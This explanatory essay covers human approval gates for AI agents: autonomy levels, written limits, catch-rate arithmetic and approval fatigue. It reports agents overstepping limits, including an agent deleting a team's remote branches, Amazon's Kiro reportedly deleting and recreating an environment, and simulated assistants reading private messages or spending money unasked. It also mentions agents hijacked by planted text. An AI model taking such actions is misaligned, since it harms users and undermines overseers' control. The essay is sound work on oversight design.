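# Human approval of AI agents' actions: when it becomes undeclared autonomy, and how to keep requests few enough to be read

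## Approval gates, levels of autonomy and written limits on agents

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must stop until a person, the reviewer, approves or refuses its next action. Each action submitted to the reviewer is a request. Organisations use gates for agents that edit code, make payments or send messages, so that the agent can do most of the work while someone answerable for it decides whether individual steps go ahead.

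An approval gate depends on the reviewer reading the requests. A busy agent can raise many requests in a day, and a reviewer who approves them all unread leaves the agent about as free as it would be with no gate, although nobody decided to give it that freedom. Some terms are needed before discussing whether reviewers do this and how an organisation can keep requests few enough to read.

### From proposal to execution

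The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside one from Anthropic that stresses a language model directing its own process and tool use. For discussing approval gates, the plainer definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is enough. It defines an agent as a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment. The environment might be a laptop, a web browser or a company's code. The agent acts through tools, which are functions for tasks such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a page.

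A tool call is the model's proposal to use one of those functions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a short structured message, and ordinary code outside the model performs the operation and sends back the result. The message contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input for it, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The model reads the result and chooses the next call, and this repeats until it stops calling tools.

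One real case shows where a gate fits into this loop. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an entry in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. It can be local, on one developer's machine, or remote, on the server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. With a gate in place, the sequence would run like this:

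1. The agent calls a tool to list the remote branches. Listing changes nothing, so the application lets it run without a request.
2. The model picks out the names that fit its pattern and emits a second tool call. The tool is the command line, and the input is `git push origin --delete` followed by the names.
3. The application's code receives the call and holds it. The reviewer sees a request showing the command.
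4. If the reviewer approves, the code runs the command and the branches disappear from the server for everybody. If the reviewer refuses, nothing runs, and the code returns the refusal to the model as the result of its call.
5. The model carries on from whichever result it received. After a refusal it might ask the user which branches to remove.

In the logged case, the user may have meant only the local branches, but a reviewer can't tell that from the command. It is a valid command that developers type every week, and on another day it would be exactly what the user wanted. At a gate, a bad action is one that a responsible person who understood it and its context would refuse, so the reviewer has to know something about the context. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of such actions: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow; it misjudges the blast radius,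 meaning how much damage the action can do; text planted in a file or web page hijacks it; or the model pursues a goal of its own. The gate stops the action in the same way whatever the cause.

An approval gate has to be in code that runs before the tool does. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the result has usually come back by the time the customer's application sees anything. A gate in the application is too late for those tools, so the organisation would have to leave them off or run its own versions. A single call can also cover many actions, such as a pattern that matches forty branches or a script with a dozen steps, and the reviewer gets one request for all of them. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many things the agent has changed.

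### Approving an action, a plan or a result

A person can review an agent's work at different moments, and Claude Code offers a setting for each. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes a Manual mode for approval of each action, which stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The reviewer sees exactly what will happen next, but often little about why. Manual mode used to be the usual starting point, but interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. A model or program that does this is called an automated reviewer.

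In plan mode, the agent reads and explores, then writes out what it intends to do. In ordinary sessions, the software blocks its edits until the user approves the plan. The user can therefore review the purpose and outline of the work while they are still easy to change, but the details come later. A plan with the line "remove stale branches" doesn't specify which branches are stale or on which machine, so the user in the logged case could have approved it and still lost the remote ones. When approving a plan in Claude Code, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the rest of the work, by either letting the agent continue in auto mode or approving each edit by hand.

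In acceptEdits mode, the user reviews changes after the agent makes them instead of approving them first. The agent can freely edit and delete files in its working directory, so this mode suits work that can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action is reversible depends on what the tool does and what a rollback takes in practice, not on who authorised it. A user who reviews afterwards can restore the old text of a file under version control, but may be unable to recover deleted remote branches.

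### Levels of autonomy

These choices determine how autonomous an agent is, and engineers have long graded machines by their autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The better-known levels of driving automation for cars descend from that scale. For AI agents, TrustX adopts the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which grades an agent by the role left to its user.

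Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a single agent that can operate an ordinary computer, browse, run code and write documents. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT, and only the division of labour between user and agent changes.

| Level and user's role | How the work goes | When the agent turns to the user |
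|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | Before any action that the user has not asked for |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the tasks; the user can take over at any time | Constantly, in both directions |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work; the user comments and can pause it, but has no direct control | When it needs expertise or preferences, such as which literature to explore |
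| 4. Approver | The agent works through its own plan without seeking comments on it | Only at a blocker: a login screen, a missing key, a failure, or a consequential action that needs sign-off |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user has a log and an emergency off-switch | Never |

A level 4 "approver" in this scheme rarely hears from the agent, though the name may suggest otherwise, so a gate on every action belongs at a much lower level. Feng and colleagues give a capable agent that must consult its user before each action as an example of low autonomy, and their level 1 includes the rule that the agent executes nothing it has suggested until the user approves.

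Even so, the fit with level 1 is loose, because at that level the user does the long-range planning, while a coding agent that needs approval for each action commonly makes its own plan and asks permission for the steps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software security, instead gives this combination a separate level, its second, where the machine prepares an action and executes it on explicit approval. It also separates the operator, who answers the requests, from a supervisor, who decides which actions need them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, places agents that act with human approval on the third of five levels. So "level 2" in an organisation's paperwork means little unless the paperwork also names the scale.

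Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they hold that developers can set it separately from capability, or how well the agent performs. Developers can make a strong agent ask at every step, or let a weak one run unattended if its task is simple and well bounded. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools available. In its example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little agency but a good deal of autonomy.

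Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction by comparing an agent to an employee who may be able to do a task alone but still needs a manager's permission. Their procedure first assesses capability to set the highest feasible level of autonomy. The organisation then considers risk, reversibility and accountability to choose the level it will allow, which may be well below that maximum. A better model therefore doesn't by itself justify removing an approval gate, which remains a decision that someone has to make and can be asked to explain.

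A definition of autonomy based on design describes the involvement that developers have provided for, but a user may supply less. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this by listing "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver level. They also propose measuring autonomy by running the agent with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes its tasks. This test finds the least involvement the agent needs to succeed, but it doesn't measure how carefully a busy person looks at the thousandth request.

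### The envelope

A level of autonomy specifies the person's part in the work, but not which systems the agent may access or how much it may spend. Those belong in the agent's envelope, the written and enforced limits within which it may act without asking.

Claude Code follows a boundary that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", because its automated reviewer searches the transcript for such statements at every check. But the software condenses long conversations, and Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost if the message containing it is dropped. To guarantee that an action is blocked, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that applies in every mode. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues more generally that a "behavioral envelope" should be written as policy that software evaluates while the agent runs, with a record of each decision, rather than as guidance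 in natural language.

A short envelope for the branch-cleaning agent might read as follows.

- **Systems.** The agent may delete branches in one named repository, and only those whose commits are already part of the main branch. Its credential opens no other repository, and the deletion tool rejects any branch that fails the check.
- **Spending.** It may use up to $20 a day in computing and model fees, after which the billing account cuts it off.
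- **Reversibility.** The deletion tool records each branch's name and last commit before removing it, so that anyone on the team can recreate the branch.
- **Stopping.** The repository's owner and the engineer on call can each revoke the credential at any hour without consulting anybody.

Under these limits, the agent deletes finished branches without asking for approval. A branch with unmerged work falls outside them, and the organisation can choose whether the software refuses to delete it or asks for approval. The envelope thus covers routine cases and leaves the approval gate for those that need judgement. A full envelope document has many more than four entries, but each one states a limit and what enforces it.

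An agent's envelope may also need to shrink even when the agent has not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes an agent's permissions, resources, limits, approvals and environments depend on current evidence that its authority is still justified. In the paper's example, evaluators assessed a trading agent on the assumption that volatility and liquidity would be normal. A severe market disruption removes the basis for the agent's authority, although its model, tools and credentials are the same. The system can then cut the agent's position limits, require human approval, or restrict it to making recommendations. Shajari tested the scheme only against a simulated broker, so the test is better evidence that the scheme can be built than that it prevents harm in live use.

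### Approval rate, catch rate and prevalence

Three proportions describe what happens at a gate. The approval rate is the share of requests that the reviewer approves. Prevalence is the share of requests that are bad. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses.

Suppose an agent raises 1,000 requests in a month and 10 of them are bad, a prevalence of 1%. The reviewer refuses 20 requests, including 6 of the bad ones and 14 harmless ones that looked odd. The approval rate is 98% (980 of 1,000 requests), and the catch rate is 60% (6 of the 10 bad requests). A colleague who handles the same requests and refuses 20 harmless ones would also have an approval rate of 98%, but her catch rate would be zero.

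The relation between the three is simple arithmetic. Write *p* for prevalence, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

When 1% of requests are bad, the catch rate can change the approval rate by at most one percentage point. A reviewer who refuses every bad request and nothing else approves 99% of requests, while one who approves everything unread approves 100%. A high approval rate is therefore expected when bad requests are rare, and is not enough on its own to determine whether a reviewer is careful.

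The approval rate is also the only one of the three that an organisation can calculate from its logs alone, since the others require someone to know which requests were bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions and 61% of plans. To measure a catch rate, the company needed an experiment, in which a research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Of these testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. They worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at stake, so the result may not apply to people guarding their own systems.

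## Why a gate that is always approved amounts to undeclared autonomy

Anthropic's testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. At that rate, most bad actions go ahead with a person's formal approval. The agent's effective autonomy, how freely it acts in practice, is then higher than its nominal autonomy, how freely it acts according to its documentation. The levels proposed by Feng and colleagues describe nominal autonomy. When a reviewer stops reading requests, effective autonomy rises but the documentation stays the same.

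The argument that such a gate amounts to undeclared autonomy has five steps:

1. A gate prevents harm when the reviewer refuses a bad action.
2. If the reviewer refuses almost no bad actions, the agent does nearly as much harm as it would with no gate.
3. An organisation that openly allowed the agent to act alone would first have written an envelope, with limits, monitoring and a way to stop the agent.
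4. An organisation that believes a person checks every action has less reason to write one.
5. The agent therefore ends up with the freedom of a higher level of autonomy and without the limits that should come with it.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about harm. The claim that organisations with gates neglect envelopes is about how people behave, and it is harder to establish.

### The harm that remains

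Keep *p* for prevalence, here the chance that an action is bad, and *c* for the catch rate, and write *L* for the average loss when a bad action runs. The expected harm per action at a gate is

expected harm = *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*.

Without a gate, nobody refuses anything, so *c* is zero and the expected harm is *p* × *L*. A gate reduces that harm by a fraction *c*, however common bad actions are and however much harm each one does. As *c* approaches zero, the expected harm with a gate approaches the expected harm without one.

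Suppose again that an agent attempts 1,000 actions a month, 10 of them bad, and that each bad action costs $5,000 on average. The last row replaces the gate with a hypothetical envelope that blocks half of the bad actions and limits the loss from each of the others to $1,000.

| Arrangement | Bad actions that run | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, no envelope | 10 | $50,000 |
| Gate with a 60% catch rate | 4 | $20,000 |
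| Gate with a 13.6% catch rate | 8.6 | $43,200 |
| Gate with a 0% catch rate | 10 | $50,000 |
| Envelope, no gate | 5 | $5,000 |

The gate alone would do as well as this envelope only if its reviewers caught 90% of bad actions. A real envelope might be much less effective, but it reduces *p* and *L*, which don't depend on a reviewer's attention. An organisation that relies on a gate whose requests go unread may therefore be worse off than one that openly lets its agent act alone within limits.

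The formula also treats every bad action as equally harmful. If reviewers mostly notice the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to wipe a disk, the gate prevents a larger share of the harm than its catch rate suggests. It prevents a smaller share if the most harmful actions look routine, as the deletion of the remote branches did.

The size of the possible loss can matter more than whether anyone approves the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft on how banks might describe and test their agents. It compares a fully autonomous agent that can only read with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The autonomous agent carries the lower risk when the two are judged only by their possible actions.

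### What a declared level would have required

Frameworks for agent autonomy generally require more preparation as supervision decreases. Zheng and colleagues describe their top three levels as shifting control from supervision while the agent runs to governance set up beforehand, and finally to delegated authority. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* allows an agent to act without approval at the third level only within bounds authorised in advance, and only on actions that are reversible and limited in their consequences. A person must be able to veto or halt the agent in real time, and must audit a sample of its actions afterwards. If people at the level below approve requests without reviewing them, the organisation may have none of these safeguards in place.

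People have long delegated work by setting rules. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) compares this to delegating to an agent, and proposes that the agent act freely within a boundary, ask at the boundary, and escalate or abstain beyond it. The paper's stated aim is to make the boundary explicit and auditable, whether or not this reduces how often a person has to step in. Someone has to decide where the boundary lies, and an organisation that sends every action to a reviewer can put off that decision indefinitely.

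Shajari includes a Trading Governance Profile, TGP v0.1, which defines autonomy levels for trading agents from A0 to A4. An A2 agent may take a consequential action only after a person's approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, while an A3 agent acts alone within a "bounded authority envelope". Shajari doesn't offer these levels as universal, and Zheng and colleagues use A3 for a different level.

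The sample profile for TGP allows trading in three named shares, limits each order to $30,000, and limits the day's loss to 3%. It also forbids the agent to withdraw cash, modify credentials or change the risk policy. Suppose the agent misplaces a decimal point and tries to place an order for $300,000. At A3, the software rejects the order because it exceeds the limit. At A2, if no limits are written, the order goes to a reviewer for approval. A reviewer who reads the request will probably refuse it, but one who approves by habit will send the whole order to the broker. If requests are approved unread, the agent in that deployment is as autonomous as it would be at A3, but without the limits that A3 enforces.

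However, TGP doesn't require anyone to omit the limits. Shajari notes that limits on value can apply even at A1, where the agent only analyses and proposes. The sample profile combines an envelope with a gate. A person must approve any order above $20,000, and the software accepts none above $30,000. Even if the reviewer stopped reading the requests, the software would still prevent any single order from exceeding $30,000.

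Hsu and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. At their tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles a whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or when a defined hazard arises. If a T2 agent's approval log shows that people consistently accept its requests by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, however it is configured. They classify a deployment as U, for "unprofiled", when nobody has specified the envelope, the fallback or the boundaries on action. An institution that finds an unprofiled agent must fix the problem, suspend the agent's work, or document that it accepts a high risk.

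If nobody reads the approval requests and the agent has no written limits, the arrangement fits U better than T3, because T3 assumes such limits. T2 assumes them too, so an institution that followed the scheme from the start would already have them when its reviewers stopped reading. It would still lack T3's other requirements, such as hazard triggers and a tested handover to a person, but its agent wouldn't be unbounded.

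So the argument depends heavily on organisations with gates neglecting to write envelopes, and the evidence for that is thin. Hsu, a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and his co-authors report that many institutions struggle to establish which agents they are running, what those agents may do and what contains them. This is an informed judgement rather than a survey, and it doesn't separate agents with gates from agents without them. It makes the neglect plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

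### The same drift in settings

Reviewers can also gradually remove a gate by changing its settings. They usually do this by adding allow rules, each of which lets a class of actions run without a request. A developer who has approved the same test command forty times may reasonably write a rule for it. But a rule that lets the agent run any Python program is far broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start other commands.

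Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had one allowing a language interpreter such as Python, which it regards as essentially equivalent. The wording better fits shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. It could also refer to shares of the people who wrote rules, in which case about half did.

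Of all users, 62% had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A session can therefore be in Manual mode, with a gate that appears to cover most actions, while a rule written months ago lets the agent do almost anything without requesting approval.

Each of these choices is a kind of declaration, since the user has told the software to stop asking, though an employer may never hear of it. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a technology chief at the networking company Extreme Networks describes small, reasonable delegations that add up to something "nobody explicitly signed off on". The article is a vendor's opinion piece, but it describes this pattern well. An administrator can at least find a broad rule by inspecting a settings file,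 whereas an unread request can look the same as a carefully read one in a log of approvals.

These figures are limited as evidence, partly because Anthropic published them to support making auto mode the default. The 62% also includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who bypass the checks every day. Some of the bypassed sessions may have run in disposable environments with nothing valuable to damage, where a developer could sensibly do without a gate. The figures show that many users loosen or remove their gates, but not how many of them had put other limits in place first.

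### What an approval still does

Here, "always approved" means that the reviewer would approve a bad request too. A high approval rate alone doesn't show this, because even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when bad requests are rare. The argument therefore depends on reviewers catching few of the bad requests. Claude Code's users refuse plans far more often than single actions, so they can evidently be critical when a request contains something to judge.

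A run of approvals is evidence that an action is safe only if people read the requests. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that software can safely automate the decision, while frequent overrides may point to a need for more constraints. But a reviewer who approves everything would approve bad actions along with good ones, so the approvals don't help to tell them apart. An organisation that widened the agent's permissions on that evidence would be basing its policy on approvals given without attention. It would do better to look at what happened after the actions ran, such as how often someone had to undo one.

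If the actions are safe, the organisation can stop requiring approval for them, provided it writes down which actions are exempt and what limits apply. It has then declared the autonomy that the agent already had in practice. The case for keeping a gate with a very high approval rate is strongest when bad actions are rare but ruinous, which is also when the share of bad actions that reviewers catch matters most.

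A gate also slows the agent down, even if the reviewer doesn't read requests carefully. A reviewer who spends three seconds on each request can approve at most 1,200 an hour, and the agent has to wait when the reviewer goes home. If a faulty loop is deleting customer records one at a time, even a bored reviewer might question the repeated requests before the agent has deleted as many records as it could have overnight unattended. The formula for expected harm leaves out this effect because it counts each action separately and assumes a fixed number of actions.

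An organisation can get most of these benefits without asking anyone to click. Software can cap the number of deletions an agent makes per hour, or restrict the agent to office hours. Hsu and colleagues list a tamper-proof log of every tool call among the ordinary controls on an agent, separately from approval gates. A record of approvals can even mislead an investigator, who may take a name beside an action as proof that somebody considered it. Having a person present is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Drawing on automation research from well before language models, Hsu and colleagues warn that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged.

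Calling the agent fully autonomous would also be an exaggeration while the catch rate is above zero. At the 13.6% rate Anthropic measured, the gate still removes about one-seventh of the expected harm, and it can do better against damage that takes several steps. If a harmful outcome requires five separate approvals, and the reviewer has an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%.

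Assuming that each approval is independent is generous, since someone who approved the first four steps without reading them probably won't read the fifth. After a refusal, an agent may also try another command with the same effect, and each new attempt has an 86.4% chance of approval at that catch rate. It is better to judge a gate by how much harm it lets through, and whether a written limit would let through less, because no specific catch rate marks the point where a gate becomes equivalent to having none.

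### Named approvers and the moral crumple zone

An organisation could reasonably want the gate for accountability, even if no law requires a person to approve. Each approval has a named person who can answer for what happened, even when the reviewer misses most bad actions. But of the arguments for keeping a gate whose requests go unread, this one can do the most harm to the reviewer.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

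Elish applies the idea to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off backup pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

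Her case from 2018 is closer to an approval gate. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Footage showed the driver glancing down just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. The car's built-in automatic braking might have prevented the death, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

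A reviewer at a busy gate is in a similar position. The log shows that she approved the action, but she didn't choose how many requests she would receive, what each would show, or how much damage the agent's credentials could do. She did have more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had over their instruments, because she could have refused with one click. It is fair to hold her responsible for approving a bad request if she had ten to review and ample time, but if she had several hundred to fit between other tasks, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever arranged the work that way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* provides for this by giving the envelope to an accountable owner, who is a different person from the operator answering requests.

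Elish acknowledges limits to the idea. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. She also studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her cases show that a named person can take the blame without having had much control, but not that naming an approver is pointless when the approver has the time and information to decide.

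A recent outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility when an agent is involved. In December 2025, a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud. TechTarget relays a *Financial Times* report in which an anonymous source said that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior employee who called this and another recent outage "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denied that there had been a second outage. It said the December fault had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and attributed it to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than to AI.

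A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. None of these accounts establishes whether anyone approved the deletion, so the outage isn't a proven case of approval given without reading the request. Still, narrower permissions would have limited the damage whatever the engineer approved. Calling the outage "user error" also puts the focus on the engineer, although someone else may have set up the role. Amazon says its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access. This adds another person's approval, and its value will depend on how carefully the peers check what they approve.

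### How far the equivalence holds

An approval gate amounts to undeclared autonomy when reviewers catch few of the bad actions put before them and no enforced limits restrict what the agent can do. The agent then does nearly as much harm as it would without the gate, reduced only by the few refusals and whatever protection comes from a slower pace and a person nearby. If enforced limits exist but nobody reads the requests, the agent is still restricted, but the organisation has overstated its supervision and should correct its documentation. If reviewers catch most bad actions, the gate is effective even at an approval rate of 99%.

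Nobody has established how many organisations meet both conditions. An organisation can set limits before it knows its catch rate, because a spending cap or a narrow credential works whether or not anyone reads the requests.

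## What happens to reviewers' attention as requests accumulate

Approval fatigue is when reviewers take less care as requests accumulate. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and warned that after approving enough of them, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, it reported an approval rate of 97%.

Refusals fell by more than half in about five months, from 7% of requests to 3%. Approval rates alone can't show whether users became less careful, because refusals would also fall if a better model proposed fewer actions worth refusing, or if many new users arrived with safer work. The spread of allow rules should, if anything, have lowered the approval rate, because a rule removes routine requests that nobody would refuse and leaves the doubtful ones. Anthropic doesn't explain in either account how it counted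 the requests.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command avoided this difficulty, because everyone should have refused the request. The professional testers, hired for a coding study, knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Anthropic replaced only the displayed text of one request, so approving it did no damage.

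The catch rate of 13.6% comes from a sample of 1,053 people, so its margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

That fall is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people reviewing an agent's actions, but fatigue explains only a small part of their failure to stop dangerous commands. Testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands that appeared early, before they had much chance to tire. Even if an organisation cut its requests until every reviewer performed at that early rate, they would miss 83% of bad actions.

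Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people at different points in a session. Testers who click without reading reach the fiftieth request sooner, so they may have been more common in the late group. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. With one command per tester, it is also impossible to tell whether every tester had a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or one in seven read everything and the rest read nothing. An organisation would change the working conditions in the first case and choose different reviewers in the second.

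Anthropic published these results to justify a product change, and claimed that its automated reviewer had blocked 89% of the same commands. The catch rate in everyday use could be higher than 13.6%, because a developer guarding a live database might read more closely than testers with nothing of their own at stake. It could also be lower, because the planted command was plainly dangerous and many real bad actions look ordinary.

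### Fewer requests and more approvals

If reviewers tire of requests, one remedy is to let them settle some decisions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day as it sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

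The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking an airport ride. The other 7 were overreach, meaning that they went beyond anything the user had asked for. Every request described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Participants worked under one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action (34 people).** All 18 actions produced a request.
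- **Automated review (44 people).** A model had judged each action before the study. It let 8 run and sent the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

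The table gives the share of overreach requests that participants approved.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
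| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All overreach requests | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |

Participants who answered a request for every action approved 40.3% of the overreach, so they caught about 60%. They also approved 94% of the required actions, so they were not simply refusing everything. Participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreach that reached them.

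The last figure covers only the actions that participants' own rules sent back to them. The 35 people in that group faced 245 cases of overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 appeared as requests under "ask". Someone who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could write a "never" rule and wouldn't see those requests. In the group that was asked about every action, a person with the same objection had to refuse the request, which lowered that group's approval rate. Yan therefore treats the difference in approval rates as an association and doesn't claim that writing rules caused it.

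Counting every case of overreach avoids this problem. Under standing rules, 148 of the 245 overreaching actions ran (60%), compared with 40% when participants answered every request. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited extra participants for the rules group only. Among the 94 who remained from the random assignment, the gap was 25 points.

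The rules had little effect because participants seldom used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Nearly half the group chose "ask" in all four categories. This was reasonable, because they didn't know what requests would come, and a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. But many then approved actions they had earlier said they would not want. Participants had answered questions about similar actions before the task, and they approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched an action they had answered "never" to.

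Participants with standing rules answered 11 requests instead of 18 and let more overreach through. They spent slightly longer on each request, about 9.0 seconds compared with 7.9, though the requests they skipped included some of the easiest. The group with automated review offers a cleaner comparison because all its members saw all seven overreach requests, with none filtered out by rules. They answered 10 requests each, at about 12 seconds per request, yet approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than people who answered 18. Yan doesn't report a test of that difference, but there is no sign that removing eight requests improved anybody's decisions.

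Reducing the number of requests therefore can't be relied on by itself to make people read them more carefully. People may treat a request as safer once they have set rules or a model has done some checking, although Yan couldn't test why they approved more. The experiment also doesn't show that reducing requests is useless. Participants answered all 18 requests in under two and a half minutes, which is hardly enough to tire anyone, and someone whose daily load fell from 300 requests to 30 might respond quite differently.

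Some of the overreach also doesn't count as bad in the sense used for approval gates, since a sensible person might welcome a call to the airport. Without the airport call, the approval rates fall to 32% for participants who answered every request and 61% for those with standing rules, so the gap remains. None of the participants had real money or private data at risk.

### Why the two experiments found different catch rates

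Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants caught about 60% of overreach when they had to approve every action. The studies differ too much for this gap to show that ordinary consumers review better than professional testers. Overreach made up 39% of the requests in Yan's group, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could contain more than 50 requests. Yan's participants read a plain description such as "Read your recent bank transactions", while Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command in the middle of a coding task. Anthropic's test also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the overreach in Yan's study was mostly minor and might not have bothered a user.

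The content of a request can also affect approvals when the share of bad actions stays fixed. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on bad actions. Participants who saw a conventional prompt with only a short description approved 55.0% of the bad actions. Those who saw the fullest version, which showed the user's original instruction and the combined effect of the agent's steps, approved 24.2%. Their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. Each version had only 20 participants, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

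One of their scenarios shows why reviewers can miss a violation even when they are paying attention. A user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look ordinary, so a reviewer could read the whole request and still have no reason to refuse it.

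A low catch rate can therefore come from inattention, missing information or both. More rest or fewer requests might help an inattentive reviewer, but neither would show a reviewer where the invoice rows came from. Psychologists have studied several ways attention fails, mostly in settings older than AI agents.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. It can begin long before they are tired. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

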